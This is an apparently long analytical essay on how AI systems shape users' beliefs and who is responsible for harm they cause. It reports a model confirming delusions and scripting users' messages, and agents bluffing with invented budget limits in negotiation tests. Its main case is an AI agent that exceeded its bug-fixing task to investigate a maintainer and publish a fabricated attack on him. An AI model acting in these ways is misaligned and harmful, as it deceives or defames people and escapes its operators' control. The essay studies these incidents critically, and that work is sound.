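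They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, to make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to act against their own values. In one example, which closely resembles the library letter, a person who values a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though her beliefs and values are unchanged.

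A small model first discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". For those rated moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief.

| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | Share of all conversations with signs that it happened |
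| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

The most common severe risk was to beliefs, present in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 1,100. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

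The model most often distorted users' beliefs by emphatically agreeing with something they already suspected. In some conversations, it treated ordinary coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance. In others, users asked what to say to a romantic partner. The model gave them the exact words, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them, and the users came back for the next message. Some who sent these messages later regretted them and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

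When a model confirms a delusion, it shapes what a person believes. The romantic scripts are harder to classify. The model gave the user the words she asked for, but if she sends message after message without deciding what she wants to say, the model's choices gradually replace intentions she might have formed.

#### How far to trust the rates

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The headline rates depend on which conversations the model rated severe rather than moderate.

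The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. That is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate figures this small. If the process wrongly found signs of harm in one out of every 2,000 harmless conversations, it would produce a rate of 0.05%, about what they reported for beliefs. The figures are a rough indication that such cases are uncommon but real.

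Rated risk was higher when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. These users may need protection most, but a single model rated both the user's state and the risk from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have received high ratings on both. The study also does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who believes she is under surveillance, for example, might have found someone else to agree with her.

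In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, different users may have begun sending ratings, or people may have come to trust chatbots with more personal matters.

### When AI help does no harm, or some good

In an experiment described in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, telling participants whether a message's author had used AI made no clear difference to their trust in the sender. Each participant received a message with a label saying that the author had used AI, a label saying that the author hadn't, or no label. On one measure of trust, the data were 37 times as likely if the labels made no difference as if they did. On the other, they were only 4 times as likely, so a small effect remains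 possible. The experiment concerns readers' beliefs and provides little evidence about how AI affects writers.

AI conversations can also leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Luettgau and co-authors (2026), who found that such conversations increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. The second result is encouraging for voters, but it gives them no reason to prefer a chatbot to a search.

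These are also cases of shaping, if the term covers every change in what people believe, but they needn't be interference. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory because she saw good evidence against it would probably still accept the change if she knew how the conversation worked. Yet Costello and other co-authors reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The same ability can therefore improve or damage someone's judgement, depending on what the operator asks for and whether the model's claims are true.

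### Do the changes last, and would people stand by them?

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the persuasion project again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

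The effect of one conversation therefore mostly fades, at least when strangers discuss policy for 15 minutes, but a decision made before it fades can't always be reversed. A resident who skips a council meeting because of a summary can't attend it six months later, once she has forgotten the summary. Daily use of a writing assistant might renew its influence before it fades, or the user might grow used to the assistant and take less notice of it. No experiment described here tested daily use over months.

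Participants in paid studies know they are being studied, and many have little at stake. This could make them easier to influence than people making important decisions, or harder, since they may be watching for tricks. Real conversations avoid this problem but lack a comparison group, so readers need to consider both kinds of evidence. The experiments show that a model's words can cause a change, and the conversations show that people sometimes use chatbots in ways that make such influence possible.

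It is harder to find out whether people would endorse the change on reflection. Their approval at the time is poor evidence, because participants preferred the model that flattered them, and Claude.ai users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues say this may reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, and some people may be content to let a machine choose their words. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" were clearly not content, but they are a tiny, self-selected group.

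The warnings in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and her co-authors come closest to a test. Some participants learned right after writing that the suggestions had been biased, but their opinions stayed where the assistant had moved them. They may have thought it over and found the arguments good, or they may still have taken their own essays as a sign of what they believed, so that the information came too late to matter. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show each participant the opinion she had recorded weeks earlier, explain how the suggestions had moved her, and ask which opinion she wants to keep.

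## Who is responsible for what an AI system does?

The Claude.ai users who wrote "it wasn't me" were disowning their own messages. People who want to escape blame usually give a more specific excuse, that they couldn't help what happened or didn't know it would happen. These excuses match the two conditions that philosophers usually set for blame. The person must have had enough control over the outcome, and she must have known what she was doing or been in a position to know. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge.

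With generative models, everyone involved seems to have both excuses. In the library story, neither the colleague nor the engineers chose the word "will" or knew it was there. A responsibility gap is a case of harm in which no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

### How learning machines could leave nobody to blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for using it as described. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down her house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is if the candle explodes.

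Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, in response to surroundings that its makers can't foresee.
3. So neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do in a particular case.
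4. So it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible for what it does in that case.

One of his examples is a set of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so its designers have to let it make mistakes. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such machines. A program that diagnoses lung cancer, for example, is most useful where there is no specialist to check it. He also thinks society won't give these machines up, so it will have to deal with the gap.

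Matthias's argument doesn't fit a language model well, because the model's learned parameters stay fixed between updates. Its behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons, such as random sampling and the wide variety of prompts. An AI agent that can rewrite its own instructions is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is also weak. Suppose a newspaper posts 50 unchecked machine summaries a day, and one in a hundred contains a serious error (invented numbers). The chance of at least one serious error in a week is

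1 − 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

An editor who knows the error rate can be almost certain that some summary will be wrong, though nobody can predict which one. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that errors won't happen. But we often blame people because they had such knowledge. We blame a man who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street, for example, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit.

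Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. It may be the main issue for many harms, because people control whether to release a system and what to let it do. A responsibility gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the system did a kind of harm that nobody could have expected. Such cases existed before learning machines. Matthias says that if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

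### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

A case from early 2026, in which an AI agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, tests these ideas. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. He described what happened in a series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

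In February, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib's code. According to Willison (2026), the change was a minor speed improvement for a task the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue". PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that the task was open only to human contributors. Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling with a large amount of poor machine-written code, and they required a person to show that they understood any new contribution. Shambaugh closed the request and considered doing so routine.

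MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up agents on their own computers. It replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had just published about Shambaugh. The post accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed he had acted out of insecurity to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him, and it presented made-up details as facts. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

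In *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh used the account's public record to show that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. (By then the news site Ars Technica had withdrawn a report on the affair because, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* relates, it contained quotations invented by AI.)

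The agent's operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent was to manage its own schedule and blog often about its work. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

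OpenClaw agents get their personality from a text file called a "soul" document. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down. It also included instructions not to leak private information or "be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added.

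Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent worked faster than a person could have, and its prose differed from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and had the means to intervene throughout. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, which will make the account even harder for outsiders to check.

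If the operator's account is roughly true, Matthias's argument does little to excuse the operator. Although nobody could have predicted this particular post about this man, anyone who tells an agent to blog often, answer critics without asking and never stand down can expect it to eventually publish something unpleasant about somebody. The operator also chose to give up control, and could have set the agent to wait for approval before posting. We blame drunk drivers for crashes they were too drunk to prevent, because they chose to drink and drive. The operator still deserves less blame than someone who ordered the attack, just as a drunk driver deserves less than a murderer.

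### No gap, or four of them?

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap. This contradicts both the pessimists who want to restrict AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies.

Some of what happened after the attack on Shambaugh supports Tigard's view. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch and explain how the agent worked. The operator did, and eventually the agent stopped. Neither of them had to decide first whether it was a moral agent. But this worked only because the operator chose to answer, and even then nobody could identify the operator. A flexible practice of holding people responsible may also settle on a convenient culprit. So Tigard's view explains how people can go on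 holding one another responsible, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find someone who deserves it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think both sides use "responsibility" too loosely. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, any of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | The Matplotlib case |
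| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of one's intention, knowledge or control | Little or no gap, if the operator's carelessness explains the attack |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A large gap, since the operator couldn't say why the agent had attacked Shambaugh |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to citizens | Not at issue, since no public body took part |
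| Active responsibility | Recognising one's duty to prevent harm, and acting on it | A large gap, since the operator set no limit on what the agent could publish |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If a fund compensated people like Shambaugh, he still wouldn't know why it happened, and software that explained the agent's behaviour wouldn't make the agent's operator more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new liability rules alone, which they call "legal solutionism".

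They also argue that the problem predates machine learning. It has always been hard to find a culprit in a large organisation because so many people contribute a little to what it does. When a partly automated car crashes, those involved may include the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences, and each may have a good excuse. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

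Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. For OpenClaw, this might mean that an agent can't publish anything about a named person until someone has read and approved it. A tired operator could still approve every post without reading it, which is why they want people's motives and institutions to change along with the software.

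### Acting together

In *Attributing agency to automated systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm allows that machines may have limited agency but argues that they exercise it jointly with the people who direct them. To find who is responsible, we should therefore look for the people who started the collaboration, supervise it and can stop it. In *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner similarly write that a robot can't act autonomously, only together with the people who deploy and maintain it.

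Nyholm's approach fits the operator well, because the operator chose the project, gave the agent its accounts and could have shut it down at any time. The operator would be the senior partner whether or not the agent had goals of its own.

But it is hard to say that two parties acted together when one didn't know what the other was doing. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's theory of planning to separate such cases. When a person uses a system as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies. When a user and a system plan together, Yao compares them to people who act in concert. Yao also recognises "autonomous drift", and the attack on Shambaugh looks like an example, since the operator had planned for bug fixes and short blog posts, and nothing suggests that a personal attack was part of any shared plan.

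Nyholm could answer that a supervisor's role makes them responsible even if they supervise badly. That seems right, but then the operator is responsible for failing to supervise, and the idea of joint action adds little to the charge of carelessness. The idea is more useful when a person works closely with a system, as when a resident and a writing assistant write a letter together.

### Holding a machine to account

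Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They argue that an artificial agent can be the source of something morally bad, and that people can correct, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it had a mind or deserved punishment. Carissa Véliz replies that algorithms are moral zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks something that can't feel can't understand why hurting someone is wrong, so it can't be a moral agent or be accountable.

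MJ Rathbun's apology shows what they disagree about. A person who apologises sincerely feels bad about what she did and has some idea of how it felt to the other person. If Véliz is right, the agent only produced the kind of text that people write in that position. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear a sanction or repair the damage.

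For Floridi and Sanders, the point of holding a machine to account is to stop it from doing the same thing again, so the apology doesn't need to be sincere. The instruction to act more professionally and the agent's shutdown were both corrections of this kind. But anyone could start an identical agent with the same soul document an hour later, with no record of either. Such a correction is more like a product recall than a punishment, and it works only if it reaches every copy.

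It also leaves Shambaugh with no one to give him an explanation or make amends. We can therefore accept most of what Floridi and Sanders say about correcting machines and still agree with Véliz that only people can answer to him.

According to a comment by the agent itself, which Shambaugh quotes, calling the operator responsible overlooks that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt. The claim about operators is false, because the operator could turn the agent off. Even if it were true, it would be a reason to blame the operator more, because someone who can't discipline a worker afterwards has to be more careful about what she lets the worker do.

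### Blame for the nearest person, and credit for nobody

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

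The operator of MJ Rathbun was the person nearest to the attack but doesn't fit Elish's warning, because the operator had made nearly all the choices that mattered. The colleague at the newspaper might fit it. Suppose her editor expects her to check 60 summaries an hour. Reading an article and comparing it with its summary takes four minutes, so she could properly check only 15. If she misses the word "will", most of the fault is with whoever set the pace, even though her name is on the page.

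Sebastian Porsdam Mann and his co-authors also point out that people who use generative AI can deserve full blame for bad output but less credit than usual for good output. If the resident's letter about the library falsely accuses a councillor, she is to blame for sending it, but she deserves little praise for the prose if it is beautifully written.

She can fairly be blamed for the letter even if she had too little control over the text to earn credit for it, because credit and blame depend on control over different things. Credit for good writing requires her to have contributed the skill or effort that made it good, while blame requires only that she could have read the letter and decided not to send it. Similarly, a man who lends his car to a reckless friend deserves some blame if the friend hits a cyclist, but no praise if the friend drives well.

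So the imbalance should shrink as the user does more of the work. A resident who decides what the letter should argue, checks its claims and rewrites half of it has earned some of the credit and is less likely to send anything blameworthy. MJ Rathbun's operator, who by their own account contributed replies of five to ten words, would have deserved hardly any credit if Matplotlib had accepted the code.

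### Attributing a machine's conduct to people

Courts have to decide who is liable even if philosophers never agree about agency. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law already has most of what it needs, because it has never judged intent solely by what goes on in someone's mind. In the American case of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant to sell. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing to them what their employees knew, and American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form without any person reviewing them.

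Gervais and Nay separate three questions: whether something is a legal person with rights and duties (status), how the law assigns intent and responsibility for conduct (attribution), and how risk is managed through means such as regulation and insurance (governance). They would deny AI systems legal status but attribute the systems' conduct to the people and companies behind them, much as the law holds employers responsible for what employees do at work. Someone who gives an agent more discretion would bear more of the risk.

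They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The Matplotlib agent would score highly on most of them:

- *Autonomy and initiative*, or how far the system's conduct went beyond its instructions. The operator asked for bug fixes, and the agent investigated a stranger and published an attack on him.
- *Goal persistence*, or whether it kept pursuing an objective past obstacles. When Shambaugh closed its request, it tried to shame him into changing his mind.
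- *Inducement of reliance*, or whether its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it. This factor is weaker here, since Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI.
- *Opacity*, or whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did. Several models, an editable soul document and a deleted server make this very difficult.
- *Deployment context*, such as medicine, finance or use by children. Open-source software isn't such a setting, although the agent could publish to the whole world.

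Gervais and Nay suggest these factors to courts, but they are not an established test. They don't say how to weigh the factors against one another, and they intend the result to vary, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

They support the second factor with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server while the researchers' software introduced missing components, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different task. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, and they bluffed by inventing budget limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human steering, so someone should repeat the experiments independently before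 a court relies on them.

Such results make the knowledge condition easier to meet, though they don't show that the agents had intentions in Anscombe's or Bratman's sense, and Gervais and Nay don't claim that they do. Once it is common knowledge that negotiating agents bluff, a company that deploys one can't plausibly claim to be surprised when it bluffs. Similarly, the next person who tells an OpenClaw agent never to stand down will have less of an excuse than MJ Rathbun's operator did. Part of Matthias's gap should therefore close as people learn how these systems tend to behave, unless new systems change faster than people learn.

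#### Why not make the system a legal person?

Some legal scholars want to close the gap by giving AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. Gervais and Nay object that this would let people shift blame onto something that can't be punished or shamed, and whose money would come from its developer or deployer anyway. The bioethicist in Truthdig calls this danger "responsibility laundering".

Gervais and Nay compare AI systems to animals. The law can make an owner pay for a dog's bite regardless of what the dog intended, and without treating it as a person. The case for holding people liable is stronger with AI, because people design AI systems and choose what to train them for.

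#### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024, a passenger had relied on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), but the tribunal rejected this argument.

Air Canada would have been responsible whether its chatbot was a tool or an agent. If the chatbot was a tool, its sentences were information on the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for them as it was for every other page. If it was an agent, it was working for Air Canada, and a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers. To avoid responsibility, the airline needed the chatbot to be an independent party, like a travel agency with its own premises and bank account, but it wasn't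 one.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent because, as Lee and colleagues note, it doesn't bind courts in the United States and it concerned a straightforward consumer dispute. A California law signed in October 2025 has since ruled out the same excuse. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil case by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute that the system caused the harm or argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

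### Where attribution runs out

Shambaugh observed that whoever deployed an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it is running on. He knows what MJ Rathbun's operator did but not who the operator is, so he would have trouble suing. The proposal in Truthdig would give every agent a publicly named "human-of-record", who sets the limits of what it may do, can always stop it and answers for what it does. Operators who want to stay hidden won't volunteer, so websites would have to recognise agents and refuse those without a human-of-record.

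Identifying everyone involved doesn't settle how much responsibility each of them bears. Gervais and Nay list developers, who shape a system's behaviour; integrators, who build it into other products; deployers, who decide where and how it runs; and users, who decide whether to rely on it. In the Matplotlib case, one could argue that a model provider should have trained its model not to write personal attacks, or that OpenClaw's default settings should have prevented an agent from publishing them. The California law stops all of these people from blaming the machine, but they can still blame one another.

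Criminal law is even harder to apply because it normally requires a guilty mind, which Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute to a machine. They suggest asking whether the person who deployed the system was reckless, meaning that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would have to prove that she was aware of the risk, whereas for negligence it is enough that a reasonable person would have been. If MJ Rathbun's operator never thought about what the agent might publish, the operator was careless but not reckless. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law should be a last resort for harm done by AI.

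A court can also make someone pay without finding that anyone did wrong. If a careful company releases a well-tested system and it causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, the law may still require the company or its insurer to compensate the victim. Nobody is blamed for the harm in such a case, and perhaps nobody should be, since it would be unjust to blame people who did everything they reasonably could.

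The strategy also avoids only part of the dispute about agency. Gervais and Nay can ignore whether a system is conscious or means what it writes, but their factors of initiative and persistence require a court to find out whether the system was pursuing an objective, and which one. The experiments with useless keys and guaranteed outcomes show how difficult that can be.

Attribution also doesn't settle whether the machine itself ever deserves blame. At present this makes little practical difference, because nobody has shown that an AI system can understand a wrong and hold itself to doing better. If a future system could, its operator might still have to pay for the harm it did, just as an employer pays for the negligence of a competent adult. But when a driver looks at his phone and hits someone, the blame is his alone if his employer chose, trained and supervised him properly. To divide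 blame between an operator and an AI agent in the same way, we would have to know whether the agent could deserve any.

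## Who answers for AI-made text that a newsroom publishes?

In February 2026, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the AI agent that had attacked Scott Shambaugh. The article attributed quotes to him that an AI tool had made up, but nobody at the site blamed the tool. Newsrooms already have people whose job is to answer for a text. After a mistake like this, they mostly argue about whether the person responsible should be the reporter who used the software, the editor who approved the article, or whether it should be the company that published it.

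### Three false reports

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, covered AI. According to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards was working in bed with a fever and wanted exact quotations from Shambaugh for his outline. He tried to extract them with an experimental tool. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that exchange he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for exact quotations. Edwards said that he and his colleague had written the article without AI. Ars Technica published it on 13 February and withdrew it two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

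Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI* describes a worse invention. On 12 April the Liberty Times, a large Taiwanese daily, reported that one politician had publicly confronted another at a campaign event in Taipei. No confrontation took place. The reporter, Karen Tshuà, was covering two events at once. She gave an AI tool audio from a colleague, told it only to transcribe, and filed her story without listening to the recording again.

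Two days later the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who change parties "turncoats". The article, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, also ran in print, and the quotation stayed online until 1 May, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The editors explained in a note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation.

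| | Who could have caught the error | Who took or received the blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ars Technica | Edwards, by going back to Shambaugh's own words; an editor, by asking for the source of each quotation | Edwards claimed "full responsibility". The editor-in-chief apologised for a failure of the site's standards, and the site dismissed Edwards |
| Liberty Times | Tshuà, by listening to the recording; an editor, by asking who else had seen the confrontation | Tshuà called it entirely her own failing. The paper expressed regret but described only what she had done to correct it |
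| New York Times | The bureau chief, by finding the speech; an editor, by asking for it | The editors wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned |

Elish's warning about blame falling on the nearest person applies only partly here. Each reporter had an original and could have checked against it in minutes, so each had more control than the colleague with 60 summaries an hour.

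But editors control how the paper checks every story, while a reporter controls only one. An editor can't spot an invented quotation by reading the finished article, but she can require reporters to submit the source with every quotation, and she can avoid sending one person to two events at once. Hsu Fu, one of the two politicians in the Liberty Times story, directed his harshest criticism at the editors for this reason. In its statement, the paper didn't mention AI, explain how the error had happened or say whether it had any rules about AI tools.

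The New York Times later emailed all its freelancers about its rules on AI. In *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, Pugliese treats the email as a consequence of the Poilievre case, although the Times described it as a periodic reminder. If it was a response, freelancers were an odd audience for it, since a bureau chief had made the mistake.

Edwards and Tshuà both asked for an exact record and received something that only resembled one, so the output did not follow their instructions. The Poilievre case is a little different, because the tool's summary may have been a fair account of his views. Putting it in quotation marks made it false, since readers take quotation marks to mean that he used those words. Checking a quotation therefore requires more than checking whether it is plausible, or even whether the politician would agree with it.

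### Is it enough to endorse a text?

Shambaugh and Poilievre were quoted as saying things they had not said. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, two financial newspapers reached opposite conclusions about authors who had accepted an AI system's words as their own.

After publishing a column on American tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, the Financial Times added a note saying that he had used AI to condense a longer draft before submitting it, and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI for a Wall Street Journal column about the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him. He wanted to know whether a column reflects its author's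 original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it, and he said nobody could doubt that this was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, rated Hausmann's column as 79% AI and Druckenmiller's as 100%. Druckenmiller denies that AI wrote the whole piece. Even if these estimates are right about the wording, they can't show who thought of the arguments.

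There is a good case for Gigot's view. When a minister reads out a promise that a speechwriter wrote, the promise is the minister's, and voters can hold her to it. A person who signs a petition makes its demands her own, even though a stranger wrote them. One could also extend Frankfurt's test from desires to opinions, so that an opinion becomes a person's own when she endorses it.

Endorsement is weaker evidence when it comes after the text, because even a sincere author may not have held the opinion before he saw the draft. Many of the people whose opinions the slanted writing assistants shifted could have signed their essays sincerely. Druckenmiller's case looks stronger than most, because he says he rejected some of the tool's suggestions and he knows the subject well. Anscombe's question would be a further test. Someone who can explain, without the column in front of him, why he thinks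 the buyback is a mistake and why he used this argument and not another is doing more than agreeing with a text.

Readers may also want to know whether a columnist wrote the text himself, which his endorsement of it doesn't tell them. They know that ministers have speechwriters, but many probably still assume that columnists choose their own words, and they may take careful prose as a sign of careful thought. Druckenmiller compared his use of AI to using a calculator. That comparison holds if a column matters only for its conclusion, but it fails to the extent that writers find out whether they believe something by working out how to say it.

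The Financial Times was therefore judging how the author had produced the text, while the Wall Street Journal was judging whose opinion it expressed. Other outlets have sided with the Financial Times and gone further. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing, and that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it.

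Gigot's standard can work for opinions but not for reported facts. An opinion column is partly a statement of what the author thinks, so his endorsement helps make it true. A news report, like the list that Anscombe's detective keeps, has to match what happened. Even if the bureau chief had sincerely endorsed the sentence about turncoats, Poilievre still wouldn't have said it. Columns also contain facts, so a columnist's endorsement is enough for only part of his text.

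A byline is also meaningful only if the named author agreed to its use. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for the Cleveland Plain Dealer, found her byline on a story that the paper's website had published during her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that she had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site replaced her name with that of an "Express Desk", which produces stories with AI tools and has staff review them.

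### What gets lost when a model summarises

Hausmann, like the colleague in the library story, asked for a shorter version of an existing text. Newspapers now routinely use AI for this. In Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*, Tobitt quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that it uses AI to summarise articles. Tobitt also reports that the Independent has run a separate website and app of AI summaries since early 2025.

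In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), the philosopher Uwe Peters and the medical researcher Benjamin Chin-Yee measured one way such summaries go wrong. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the texts supported. For example, a study might report that a drug helped the patients in one trial, and the summary might state that the drug helps patients. The wording changes only slightly, but the summary drops the limits that the researchers had put on their finding.

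Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and found an odds ratio of 4.85. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so how much more often the models overgeneralised depends on the human rate. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.11 and the models' odds would be about 0.54. The models would then overgeneralise in about 35% of cases, which is three and a half times as often rather than 4.85 times. If the human rate were 40%, the models' rate would be about 76%, less than twice as high.

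Developers have replaced most of these models, so the rates don't describe the tools in newsrooms today. Scientific papers are also more heavily qualified than most local news. The study still suggests that an editor should check a summary's qualifications against the source, as well as its names and figures, because an overgeneralised sentence doesn't look wrong by itself. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering the model's temperature setting, among other remedies.

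### Label it or check it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers (those who use AI systems professionally, including newsrooms) to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newsroom can omit this disclosure only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers law enforcement.

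The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain what these words mean. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

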